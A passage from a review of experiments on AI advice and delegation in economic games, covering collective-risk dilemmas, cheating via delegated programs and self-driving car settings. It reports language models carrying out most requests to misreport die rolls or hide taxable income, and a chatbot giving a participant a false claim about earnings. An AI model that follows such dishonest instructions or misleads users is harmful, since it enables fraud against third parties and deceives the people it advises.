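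This counts against the worry that an agreeable assistant makes selfish people more selfish and generous people more generous. It does not show whether advice increases a group's total contribution. Suppose that without advice half the players would contribute 4 tokens and the other half 16, an average of 10. Advice that moves them to 7 and 15 narrows the gap from 12 tokens to 8 and raises the average to 11. Advice that moves them to 5 and 13 narrows the gap by the same amount but lowers the average to 9.

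Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from the standard chatbot's conversations to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, these models were about as agreeable as the standard chatbot, with no clear trend over time.

A trial registered in July 2026 is designed to show more directly what people ask AI assistants in these games and what the assistants recommend. In *AI Assistance, Social Preferences, and Beliefs in Economic Games*, Jiang and Ye (2026) plan to have 500 to 600 people play dictator, trust and public goods games twice. In the second session, most can consult an AI assistant and will record their questions and its answers. The others will play both sessions without AI, to measure how much choices change simply because people have played before. The trial is scheduled for 21 September to 31 December 2026.

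### Whether people discount advice from a machine

*Chatbot or Humanaut?* found a preference for human advice, which fits the idea that people discount machine recommendations, but newer experiments suggest the opposite. Participants in the donation experiment rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy than human advisers and its advice as more convincing. These ratings didn't lead to different donations, and the amount people had in mind before the conversation strongly predicted what they gave, whichever adviser they had.

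In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) found that a chatbot could steer investors more effectively than people with a financial incentive to persuade them. Participants chose between two virtual funds, one of which was clearly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share choosing it by over 20 percentage points, while one promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Telling participants that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice did not weaken its influence. However, the choice did not require participants to weigh their own gain against somebody else's.

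Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra (2024), in *AI Advice and Cooperation*, tested the effect of disclosing an AI adviser's instructions in a prisoner's dilemma with 500 people. Players earned 5 points each if both cooperated and 2 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 7 and the other earned 1. Most participants could talk to GPT-4o for four minutes before choosing. The researchers had instructed it to promote either cooperation or defection, and they told some participants which.

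Even when participants knew the chatbot was biased, it moved both their choices and their expectations about the other player in the direction it promoted. Among those who didn't know, only the chatbot promoting defection clearly changed choices, which resembles the asymmetry in the flood game.

This doesn't necessarily mean that informed participants trusted the chatbot, because they also knew that the other player had access to a chatbot with the same bias. If both players receive advice to cooperate, each has more reason to expect the other to cooperate, and conditional cooperators would then be more likely to cooperate themselves. A cleaner test of whether people discount biased advice would tell participants about their own adviser's bias and give the other player no adviser.

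In the same experiment, the chatbot promoting cooperation told one participant that cooperating would maximise their earnings. This was false, because defecting earned more whatever the other player did. But if both players had believed it and cooperated, each would have earned 5 points, rather than the 2 each would get if both defected.

### Advice as an excuse

People sometimes behave more selfishly when they can find a justification for it, which researchers call moral wiggle room. Babin and Chauhan suggested this as one possible reason why AI advice produced less cooperation than human advice. Advice that lists considerations on both sides lets readers pick the one that suits them. For example, the AI advice for the dictator game included fairness and altruism, but also the fact that giving nothing would maximise the player's own tokens.

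The flood game cannot separate this explanation from others. The selfish adviser told players that low contributions were rational, which could have given them an excuse, but it also played down the risk and told some players that others would free ride. Any of these could have lowered contributions. The chatbot in the prisoner's dilemma also changed what people expected from the other player, so they may have defected because they expected the other player to defect.

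Giving decisions are more informative about whether people use advice as an excuse, because the recipient makes no choice that the giver has to predict. In the donation experiment, ChatGPT affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. If people mainly used this reassurance as an excuse, those who consulted the chatbot should have given noticeably less. They gave slightly less, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

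Other people might also accept advice as an excuse. In Leib and colleagues' die-rolling experiment, participants shifted some responsibility onto their adviser. Maier and colleagues report that in a later experiment, the source of advice affected how responsible people seemed for selfish behaviour, but not how much others paid to punish it.

In most of these experiments, participants did not choose whether to receive advice. Outside the laboratory, someone who wants an excuse can choose when to consult an assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for a related pattern by asking people, before each decision, whether they wanted to discuss that task with AI instead of a later one. People tended to choose tasks where they later found the conversation useful or enjoyable, not tasks where it pushed them further towards what they already wanted to do.

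## Delegation as a commitment in collective-risk games

Fixing a delegate's instructions before play commits the principal to them for the whole game. This can help a group, because people often retaliate against low contributors by paying less themselves. A principal whose instructions are fixed can't cut contributions in anger, or stop paying mid-game because the others look likely to cover the cost.

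But the principal also loses the ability to correct course. Suppose four people need a total of 80 coins after ten rounds, and each instructs a delegate to pay 2 coins a round, which would reach the target exactly. If one principal enters a wrong setting and the delegate skips two rounds, the total is 76 and the group misses its target. Four people playing directly would see the gap, and two of them could each pay 2 extra coins in the last round.

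### Acting through programmed machines

The first experiments on this question used bargaining games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) had people play this and similar games either directly or by programming an agent to act for them. People were fairer when they programmed an agent.

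De Melo and colleagues argue that programming an agent can make people fairer because they have to decide how it should respond to every offer it might receive. In their view, comparing all these cases encourages people to be consistent, and a norm such as an even split is an easy way to achieve this. There were good reasons to expect the opposite, since companies use human go-betweens to distance themselves from unpopular decisions, and some earlier studies had found that people drove a harder bargain through a programmed negotiator than in person.

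The machine itself may contribute little to the increase in fairness. Economists have long used the strategy method, in which players state in advance what they would do in each possible situation. De Melo and colleagues found that this method increased fairness as much as programming did, according to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022). But the effect may not extend to every game, since De Melo and colleagues cite a study of the prisoner's dilemma and chicken in which deciding in advance made no difference.

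They also found that people were less fair towards an agent representing somebody else than towards a person playing directly. If everybody delegates, the two effects oppose each other, because each principal has a reason to write a fairer rule but faces agents instead of people.

In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), the same three researchers then studied social dilemmas. The first experiment had 96 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* Each participant was grouped with three others and had to decide whether to turn on the air conditioning when their car stopped, which made them more comfortable but harmed the environment. Half decided in the moment and half programmed the car in advance, and those who programmed it cooperated more. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* later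 reported the same effect.

The researchers think this happens because programming makes the immediate selfish reward less prominent. Gratch had expected machines to make people more selfish and was surprised by the result, according to *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2019). The experiments had 1,225 participants in total, and the effect also appeared in an abstract version of the game without cars.

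One of these experiments suggests that commitment is not the whole explanation. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that people still cooperated more through programmed cars when they could reprogram them. Thinking a decision through in advance may therefore help even if the decision isn't binding. Delegation combines advance thought with commitment, so an experiment that compares it only with direct play can't separate their effects.

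### Groups of six with a 90% risk

Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested delegation in the collective-risk dilemma. They kept the original game's six players, 40 coins per player, ten rounds and target of 120 coins. Players could pay 0, 2 or 4 coins per round, and the risk of loss if the group missed the target was 90%.

Some participants chose one of five ready-made delegates. The researchers labelled these only with letters, so that names wouldn't sway the choice:

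- Three delegates paid a fixed amount every round: 0, 2 or 4 coins.
- The compensator paid only if the other five players had paid 10 coins or less in total in the previous round.
- The reciprocator paid only if the others had paid 10 coins or more.

Five players pay 10 coins in total if each contributes a fair share of 2. All the delegates stopped paying once the group had reached 120.

Other participants set up their own delegate by choosing its first payment, a threshold for the others' total, and how much it would pay when that total was above, equal to or below the threshold. In some further groups, three people played alongside three delegates taken from successful groups.

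| How the group played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Through ready-made delegates | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Through delegates they set up | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| Three people and three delegates | 16 | 11 (69%) |

The improvement is large, but chance could explain it. Across both kinds of delegation, 20 of 23 groups succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 groups that played directly. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about one time in six. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to delegate or play directly, because the groups that played directly came from an earlier experiment.

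The most popular ready-made delegates were the compensator and the one that always paid 2 coins, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021). Participants chose the non-paying delegate less often than a model of direct play had predicted. Most participants said they wanted to maximise the group's chance of success. Among those who set up their own delegate, 41% wrote a compensating rule, 31% had it always pay 2 coins and only 8% had it never pay.

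Delegating rules out only unplanned retaliation, because a principal can write planned retaliation into the delegate's rule. Suppose five delegates in a group are reciprocators, which each pay 2 coins in the first round, and the sixth never pays. Each reciprocator sees the other five players pay only 8 coins in that round, so all five reciprocators stop paying and the group fails. Compensators would keep paying. Even so, Fernández Domingos and colleagues consider compensation mostly selfish, because it lets others pay first, and they recommend that future work encourage reciprocal responses instead.

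The mixed groups did little better than all-human groups. The three human members could still change their minds, so only half of each group had made a commitment. People also tended to blame the delegates. In the five mixed groups that failed, 80% of the human players thought that people had contributed more than the delegates, although the delegates had contributed very slightly more.

Most participants who had delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time. Earnings varied more among them than among participants who played directly, and Han and colleagues, in their review of AI and social behaviour, suggest that unequal earnings may explain this reluctance. People who had set up their own delegate were more willing to delegate again than those who had chosen a ready-made one.

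### Groups of four with a 50% risk

A larger experiment by many of the same researchers produced a less favourable result. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) recruited 460 people online and put them into 115 groups of four. Each player again had 40 coins and ten rounds, but the target was 80 coins and the risk of losing everything after a failure was 50%.

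The lower risk changes the incentives considerably. If all four players contribute the same amount, each can expect to keep the following:

| Group total | Paid by each player | Coins each player expects to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 78 | 19.5 | 10.25 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 92 | 23 | 17 |

If a group contributes exactly 80 coins, each player keeps 20 for certain. If it contributes nothing, each player has an even chance of keeping 40 coins or none, which is also worth 20 on average. Narrowly missing the target is worse than either. With a total of 78, each player has paid 19.5 coins and has only an even chance of keeping the other 20.5, which is worth 10.25 on average.

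The dilemma is also unusual. If the other three players each pay 20 coins, the fourth can pay 20 and keep 20, or pay nothing and have a 50% chance of keeping 40. A player who cares only about average earnings has no reason to prefer either option. But if the fourth player pays nothing, the other three each keep 10 coins on average instead of a certain 20. If the risk of losing the remaining coins were 90%, paying nothing would cost the fourth player 16 coins on average.

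The researchers independently varied whether participants played directly or set up a delegate, and whether they could pay only 0, 2 or 4 coins per round or any whole number from 0 to 4. Participants didn't learn until after the game that they would play it again with the same group, so they couldn't have planned the first game around the second. Those with delegates could change the settings between games.

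To set up a delegate, a participant filled in a table with four parts:

- the payment in the first round
- a first strategy, giving the payment for each average amount that the others might have paid in the previous round
- a switch point, which was a total in the shared account between 0 and 120 coins
- a second strategy, which replaced the first once the account reached the switch point

Most delegates responded to what others did. Only 16 of the 284 participants with delegates chose the same payment for every case in both strategies. Participants therefore usually committed to a way of responding, so two people with the same settings could pay different amounts in different groups.

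With five payment levels, groups that played directly did much better. In both games, 91% of the 22 groups that played directly reached the target, compared with about half of the 44 groups that delegated. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet total contributions did not differ significantly between the two kinds of group.

With three payment levels, 17 of the 22 groups that played directly reached the target in the first game, and the success rate of the 27 groups that delegated was not significantly different. The delegating groups contributed significantly more in both games. Delegation lowered the success rate in the other version of the experiment, so it did not make groups significantly more successful in either version.

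### Accurate on average but imprecise

The average contribution shows what total the groups were aiming for, but not how many reached it. Suppose the target is 80 coins and four delegating groups finish with 68, 74, 86 and 92. Their average is 80, but two of them miss the target. Whenever totals are spread evenly above and below 80, about as many groups fail as succeed, not counting those that land exactly on the target.

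The misses are expensive for the players. If the members of each group pay equal shares, players in the four groups can expect to keep 11.5, 10.75, 18.5 and 17 coins respectively. The average is about 14.4, compared with 20 if nobody had paid anything.

Groups with imprecise delegates should therefore aim above the threshold. If each of the four groups paid 12 more coins, their totals would be 80, 86, 98 and 104. All would succeed, and players would keep 17 coins on average. They would waste some coins, but fewer than they would lose by failing half the time.

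With three payment levels, the delegating groups did overshoot in the first game, paying 91.78 coins on average, almost 12 more than necessary. In the second game, the average fell to 79.85. Terrucha and colleagues describe this as a correction, and it did reduce overpayment. But an average so close to the target keeps groups safe only if their totals vary very little, and the totals of delegating groups still varied more than those of groups playing directly.

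The design of the delegates probably contributed to both errors. To stop paying at 80, a principal had to use the delegate's only switch, setting the switch point to 80 and entering zero for every case in the second strategy. A principal also couldn't tell the delegate to pay more if the group had only 66 coins with two rounds left, because the table had no place for the round number and the switch worked only when the account reached a given amount.

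People who played directly did not have this difficulty. Many paid more than 2 coins a round early in the game and less than 2 later, when they could see how much was still missing. Hardly any delegates did this. They were more likely to pay above the fair share throughout the game, which very few people did when playing directly.

The delegates' limited settings, rather than delegation itself, may therefore explain much of the failure. A delegate that knew the round number and the remaining shortfall could pay its share of the gap near the end. A delegate based on a language model could in principle do this from a written instruction. In a statement from the Brussels university VUB, Lenaerts, who led the study, attributes the result to the tools' lack of flexibility and says people need to keep thinking about how they configure them.

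### Unequal contributions within groups

Delegation also made earnings more unequal within groups, whichever set of payment levels people used. This can happen even when a group succeeds. In an extreme case, two delegates pay 4 coins every round and two pay nothing, so the group reaches exactly 80. The principals of the two who paid end up with nothing, while the other two keep 40 coins each. The group total is the same as if everyone had kept 20.

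When people play directly, someone who has contributed more than the others can give less and let them catch up, but a principal can't do this after delegating. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that some delegates may have kept making up for others' low contributions, which would have held the group total steady while widening the gap between members.

Participants who delegated paid in more rounds than those who played directly, so by that measure they were more cooperative. But this does not necessarily show that delegation helps, because generous delegators could have been subsidising the others without being able to stop.

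### The second game

In delegating groups, people increased their contributions in the second game if they had failed the first, and reduced them if they had succeeded. Among groups that played directly, those that had failed the first game contributed significantly less in the second than those that had succeeded, and were less likely to reach the target.

Terrucha and colleagues give several possible reasons. People with delegates may have seen a low contribution as a mistake in the settings instead of a betrayal. They could see how the others had programmed their delegates, which might have shown that a low contributor wasn't simply free riding. They had also made their decisions in advance, so they didn't have to react to each payment as it happened. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

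Part of the rise may have a simpler explanation, regression to the mean. A delegating group's total depended partly on how its members' settings happened to interact. Groups failed when their totals were low, so after some new settings their totals would probably have risen even without deliberate correction. For the same reason, totals in successful groups would probably have fallen. The researchers found both changes, which are consistent with both deliberate correction and regression to the mean.

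The evidence that direct groups gave up is also weak, because only seven of them failed the first game, compared with 29 delegating groups. The contrast is most relevant to situations that groups face repeatedly. Even if delegation keeps people willing to try after a failure, they benefit only if their delegates become precise enough to succeed.

### When the mistakes happen before play

*Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) offers a different explanation of why delegation might help. In its model, which does not include anger or betrayal, people who play directly and people who delegate have the same intentions and differ only in when they make mistakes.

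The model uses the six-player game with a 90% risk. Each simulated person intends to follow one of five strategies: always pay 0, always pay 2, always pay 4, copy the others' average payment, or do the opposite of what the others do so as to compensate. The person can then make one of three kinds of mistake:

- When playing directly, they may pay the wrong amount in any round.
- When programming a delegate, they may enter any of its four settings wrongly.
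- When choosing a ready-made delegate, they may pick the wrong one.

A delegate then carries out its instructions perfectly, whether or not they are what the principal intended.

The researchers let a population of 100 people copy strategies that earned more, with occasional random changes, and calculated how common each strategy became in the long run. They then estimated the overall success rate:

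success rate = sum over strategies of (long-run share of the strategy × success rate of groups that all use it)

Without mistakes, always paying 2, copying and compensating are each used by about a third of the population. Groups using any of these strategies almost always succeed. Mistakes make the strategies less reliable, and more of the population never pays. When people play directly, even a small chance of error has this effect.

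Choosing a ready-made delegate succeeded more often than playing directly as long as the chance of a mistake was below about 45%. For programming a delegate, the limit was about 16%. Below these limits, committing to a possibly flawed strategy that a machine carries out perfectly is better than risking mistakes in every round.

Much of this advantage arises because people who delegate have fewer chances to make a mistake. Six people who intend to pay 2 coins in each of ten rounds reach exactly 120, so a single missed payment can make them fail. They make 60 decisions, and if each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 60 are right is about 0.2%. If they instead choose ready-made delegates, they make only six decisions, and the chance that all six are right is 53%. If they program their delegates, with 24 settings between them, the chance is 8%, although not all of the settings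 affect play. Mistakes can cancel out, so these aren't the groups' chances of success, but they show how unequal the comparison is.

The researchers used the same error rate throughout because there was no experimental evidence for anything better, but someone might be much more likely to misunderstand a table of settings than to enter the wrong payment. The model also leaves out the main advantage of playing directly, which is that players can notice a shortfall and make up for it. The 2025 experiment suggests this omission matters, because people playing directly were good at landing close to the target.

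When the simulated people could choose whether to delegate, most delegated if the chance of error was below about 38% for ready-made delegates or 9% for programmed ones. Ready-made delegates therefore have the advantage in the model, but people in the 2022 experiment were more willing to delegate again if they had been able to set up their own. People who don't know how often they make mistakes may value control more than the model assumes.

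### Why the two experiments disagree

The 2022 and 2025 experiments differed in several ways at once, and only one of the differences has a separate test:

| | 2022 | 2025 | Tested separately with delegates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players in a group | 6 | 4 | No |
| Risk of loss after failure | 90% | 50% | No |
| Payment levels | 3 | 3 or 5 | Yes, in the 2025 experiment |
| Delegates stopped at the target | Always | Only if the principal arranged it | No |
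| Participants | Mainly students, in a laboratory | Recruited online | No |

The number of payment levels explains part of the disagreement, and it mainly affected people who played directly. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that with five levels, a reluctant player can pay 1 coin instead of nothing, which provokes the others less and helps keep cooperation going. A commitment would then have less room to improve cooperation. But delegating groups in the 2025 experiment were not significantly more successful with three levels either, so using three levels was not enough to reproduce the benefit found in 2022.

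Group size may also matter. Coordinating six people is harder than coordinating four, and a delegate that responds to the group's total or average payment does not react to a single free rider, who might annoy a human player. In the 2024 model, delegation did better over a wider range of error rates when groups were larger. This prediction fits the two experiments, but it comes from simulated players. Nobody has yet compared delegation in groups of four and six while keeping everything else the same.

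The effect of risk is harder to predict. At 90%, players have a strong reason to reach the target, and a free rider puts almost everything at stake, so Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people may react more emotionally to selfish behaviour. Commitment would then prevent more damage. Groups that played directly in 2025, at 50% risk, succeeded more often than those in 2022, at 90%, even though players at 50% lose nothing on average by giving up and might be expected to fail more often. Earlier experiments had varied the risk in direct play, but not with delegates.

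Chance could also explain why the results differ. The 2022 benefit is based on 35 groups and a comparison without random assignment, while the 2025 disadvantage with five payment levels is based on 66 groups in a single experiment and is much clearer statistically. The 2025 result is therefore stronger evidence about its own game, but it doesn't show that delegation would also fail in a larger group facing a 90% risk. Testing that would require repeating the 2025 experiment with six players, and separately with a 90% risk, using the same delegates each time.

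## Delegation and selfish or dishonest instructions

Fixing instructions in advance may stop people from retaliating in anger, but delegation also separates them from the results of their decisions, because another person or a machine carries out the act. Researchers call this separation moral distance. A taxpayer who would never write a false figure on a form might still tell an accountant or a machine to keep the bill as low as possible.

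### Why asking may be easier than doing

People often pass up profitable lies because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, or have others see them that way. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that delegating to a machine weakens this reluctance, especially when the person delegating can leave the instruction vague. In *Tempted to cheat*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Zoe Rahwan compares such delegation to sending a drone into a shop to fetch an item instead of shoplifting in person.

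The effect predates AI. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe a version of the dictator game in which people could choose someone else to give on their behalf. They tended to choose the agents who gave least, and donations fell. Köbis and colleagues similarly found that principals who could choose a delegate by its record of reporting die rolls preferred dishonest ones, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

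### Ten die rolls

In Köbis and colleagues' first experiment, 597 people watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some reported the rolls themselves, while the others had to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

| Who reported | What the principal had to do | Honest participants |
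|---|---|---|
| The participant | – | 95% |
| A program following rules | State what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Choose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of past reports | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did were about as honest as people who had to delegate in the first experiment. About half delegated whichever method they were offered, although the researchers had expected more to do so when the instruction could stay vague. People therefore don't seem to have sought out the vague methods as cover for dishonesty.

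The honesty rate for the dial is hard to interpret on its own because only one of the seven settings counted as honest. People who set it at random would have been honest 14% of the time, about as often as the participants were. But at least a quarter of participants chose maximum profit, compared with the 14% expected from random choice. The pattern also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

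A quarter of people cheated even when they had to spell out every false report, a result that Köbis and colleagues hadn't predicted and that vagueness can't explain. Moral distance alone may lower honesty, although some participants may have treated the rules as a programming exercise.

### What a vague goal hides

A principal who turns a dial towards profit may not know exactly what the program will do. If that ignorance makes cheating comfortable, explaining the program should reduce it. *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, by Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, tested this with 788 people, who all used the dial. Some could preview the reports that each setting would produce. Separately, the researchers varied the labels, so that for some people the dial ran from "maximize honesty" to "maximize cheating".

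The preview made no significant difference, although people who had it tried 7.5 settings on average, compared with 2.8 without it. Labels with the words "honesty" and "cheating" raised the share choosing the honest setting from 11% to 30% and lowered the share choosing the most dishonest one from 31% to 20%.

The vague goal, then, probably hides the fact that the program's behaviour is cheating, not the behaviour itself. Engelmann and colleagues also raise a more innocent explanation. Maximising profit sounds reasonable in a paid experiment, so some people may not have realised they were doing anything wrong. This can't explain the fifth of participants who chose the maximum when it was labelled "cheating".

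### Agents that refuse and agents that don't

People usually instruct chatbots in ordinary language, so Köbis and colleagues next asked 390 principals to write instructions for a person and for a chatbot. The principals reported asking for some cheating in about 25% of these instructions, roughly the same as with explicit rules and far less than with the dial. Their requests to people and to chatbots did not differ significantly.

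In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, GPT-4 and 975 people received the instructions, and the people could earn 5 cents for each report that matched what the principal wanted. When asked to cheat as much as possible, the people complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. Many of the people who refused gave up money to report honestly. Delegating to AI could therefore increase cheating even if principals never ask for more of it.

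In a follow-up test without added safeguards, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests and Llama 3.3 with 79%. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for current systems.

The researchers then tried three warnings. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, the second said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third forbade misreporting outright. They placed each warning in the system's background instructions or at the end of the principal's message. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating in all six combinations of warning and placement. The other three models mostly kept cheating unless the outright ban came at the end of the principal's message.

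A principal who wants to cheat won't add that ban. A company could append it automatically, as the researchers did, but the company would have to foresee each kind of cheating and write a rule against it.

### From a die roll to a shared fund

The die-roll task isn't a social dilemma, because lying takes money only from the research budget. Köbis and colleagues' tax experiment comes closer. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of whatever they declared went to the Red Cross. Hiding income therefore took money from a charity, which is an externality. But participants got nothing back from the charity, so cheating by everyone didn't leave them all poorer.

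That changes when taxpayers share what the tax pays for. Suppose four people earn 100 coins each and owe 35, and every coin of tax pays for services worth 0.4 coins to each of them. Each person ends up with 121 coins if all four declare their income and 100 if nobody does. Someone who hides all their income while the other three pay ends up with 142, and someone who pays while the other three hide theirs ends up with 79. Whatever the others do, hiding all of one's income gains 21 coins and takes a total of 42 from the other three, so it is free riding in a public goods game.

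In the experiment, principals wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and AI agents 82.9%. The difference is small, but across a whole country it would cut revenue from the tax by about 2.5%. The estimate comes from 695 people, after the researchers removed about a quarter of the original sample for instructions that made no sense, often because the writer had misunderstood the task.

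The larger difference was again in compliance. Human agents carried out 26% of the requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 carried out 61%. Suppose all four taxpayers in the example ask their agents to hide everything, and agents who refuse declare the full amount. Disobedience is normally a problem for an agent's principal, but here each refusal protects the other three taxpayers. At the compliance rates above, the group would lose an average of 22 coins with human agents and 51 with GPT-4.

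### First results from four games

Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis are testing delegation in games with another player. They designed their study, *Delegation to artificial intelligence in social dilemmas*, for 3,200 participants, and RC Trust (2026), the German research centre where they work, has reported first results. Participants play the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift and the stag hunt. They decide for themselves, have to delegate, or choose whether to delegate. The AI delegates follow rules, pursue goals, learn from training data or respond to written prompts.

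Delegation increased generous choices in the dictator game but reduced cooperation in the other three. In all four games, people were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more than playing for themselves. RC Trust has published only the direction of these effects, not their size or a breakdown by type of delegate, so readers cannot tell whether vague instructions caused the fall in cooperation.

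People can cooperate less out of caution rather than selfishness. In the stag hunt, for example, a principal who doubts that the other player will cooperate may choose the hare because it is safer. Delegation might reduce cooperation in this way, by making people less sure of each other.

The dictator result also conflicts with an earlier experiment. Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, gave people $10 to divide with a recipient and let them involve ChatGPT, which told the recipient the code needed to collect the payment. About 35% involved ChatGPT, although this took much longer, and they gave significantly less than the others. The two groups may have differed from the start, since people chose whether to involve ChatGPT, but generous people were more likely to do so, which should have raised that group's average gift.

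The two experiments used AI differently. Terrucha and Köbis's participants instructed a delegate that made the choice, while Tontrup and Sprigman's used ChatGPT to carry out a transfer. Standards of fairness may also matter. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, found that people consider an unfair split less appropriate when a language model makes it on someone's behalf. People who expect that reaction might instruct a delegate to give more, but nobody has shown that this explains the higher giving.

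### Handing over a hard decision

People may also delegate a moral decision when the only benefit to them is relief from making it. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments on this with 5,639 participants. Each participant could direct a donation to either a mosquito net for one child or vitamin supplements for seven. The researchers carried out one in ten of these donations, and the choice never affected the participant's pay. Some participants could delegate the decision to an AI system, and others could delegate it to another participant.

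In the first experiment, 17% delegated to AI and 7% to a person. In the second, which used broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 28% and 18%. Most people still decided for themselves, but the rates of delegation to AI are striking given that surveys often find people don't want machines to make moral decisions.

Hüholt and Szech think that AI makes it easier to shift responsibility, because people can persuade themselves that it will decide well. To test this, they told some participants that the donation was only hypothetical. Participants delegated to AI more often when the donation was real (30%, compared with 26%), as the theory predicts. Those who could delegate to AI also rated its moral abilities slightly higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5, compared with 2.63). Ratings didn't change among those who could delegate only to a person.

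Delegation to people, by contrast, fell from 21% to 16% when the donation was real, which the researchers hadn't expected. If people delegate mainly to escape responsibility, real consequences should have increased delegation to people too. Participants may instead have been reluctant to trust a stranger with a decision that mattered. This explanation fits better with the reasons people gave in the first experiment, where 44% of those who delegated to AI said it would decide better and only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility.

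The experiment doesn't show that AI made decisions more selfish, because nobody could profit. The researchers also trained the AI system on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so its decisions imitated theirs.

### Choosing the settings of a self-driving car

When people delegate driving to a car, someone has to decide long before an accident what the car should do in one. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys in the United States about cars that must kill either their passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. In the first, 76% of people said it was more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

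They were much less keen to own such a car. When people imagined riding with a relative or a colleague, their median likelihood of buying a car that protected its passengers was 50 on a 100-point scale. When the other passenger was a family member, the median for a car that minimised deaths was only 19. In another survey, people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. A program that sacrificed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for other people's cars, but 33 for respondents' own.

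An invented example shows why this can be a social dilemma. A million people each own a car and also walk. Every year, ten cars have to kill either the one person inside or five pedestrians. One owner's chance of dying this way in a year, in deaths per million, is:

| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Own car minimises deaths | 10 | 60 |
| Own car protects its passenger | 0 | 50 |

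A car that protects its passenger lowers its owner's risk of death by 10 in a million, whatever the other owners choose. But it raises the expected number of deaths among other people by five times as much. If every owner chooses such a car, everyone's risk is 50 in a million instead of 10, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

The example depends on everyone spending time both in cars and on foot. People who drive everywhere would face no risk if every car protected its passengers, so they would lose by agreeing to minimise deaths. Their interests conflict with those of people who only walk, and no agreement on settings would benefit both groups.

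A government could escape the dilemma by requiring all cars to minimise deaths, but the people surveyed mostly opposed this. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a rule and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that a rule could lead to more deaths by delaying the switch to safer cars. If the switch would save 1,000 lives a year and the rule delayed it by one year, the rule would have to save 40 lives a year for 25 years to make up the loss.

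These surveys call for caution because they asked in 2015 about cars that respondents couldn't buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues themselves say that opinion might shift. Critics also doubt that the scenario matters much in practice. Veljko Dubljević, quoted in AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, points out that accidents often stem from low-stakes decisions, such as driving slightly too fast. His point weakens the life-or-death example more than the dilemma itself, because an owner who sets a car to drive faster saves time while putting other people at risk, and that choice comes up on every trip.

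Later studies have mostly examined moral judgements rather than purchases. People tend to favour whichever group they imagine themselves in, passengers or pedestrians, but in both roles they still tend to prefer saving the larger group. *Autonomous Vehicles*, which did examine purchases, also links them to the perspective people take.

*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics settings, whether chosen by owners or mandated by governments. *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems* (2025) suggests that cars could choose at random whom to protect, so that buyers would keep some chance of protection. In the example, if every car tossed a fair coin, each person's risk would be 30 in a million. An owner could still cut that to 25 in a million by switching to a car that always protected its passenger, so half the temptation would remain.

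### A delegate that can only cooperate

Buyers might have a selfish reason to choose a restricted delegate if other people could see the restriction and respond to it. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model this in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player picks either a delegate that can only cooperate, which they call moral AI, or one that leaves the choice open. Players see each other's delegates before they act. Some players are selfish. The others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction, b, when both sides cooperate. Without AI, conditional cooperators will cooperate only if their share of the population is at least:

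κ = (P − S) / (R + b − T + P − S)

With payoffs of T = 7, R = 5, P = 2 and S = 1, and b = 3, κ is one half. If the share of conditional cooperators is less than half, everyone defects and earns 2.

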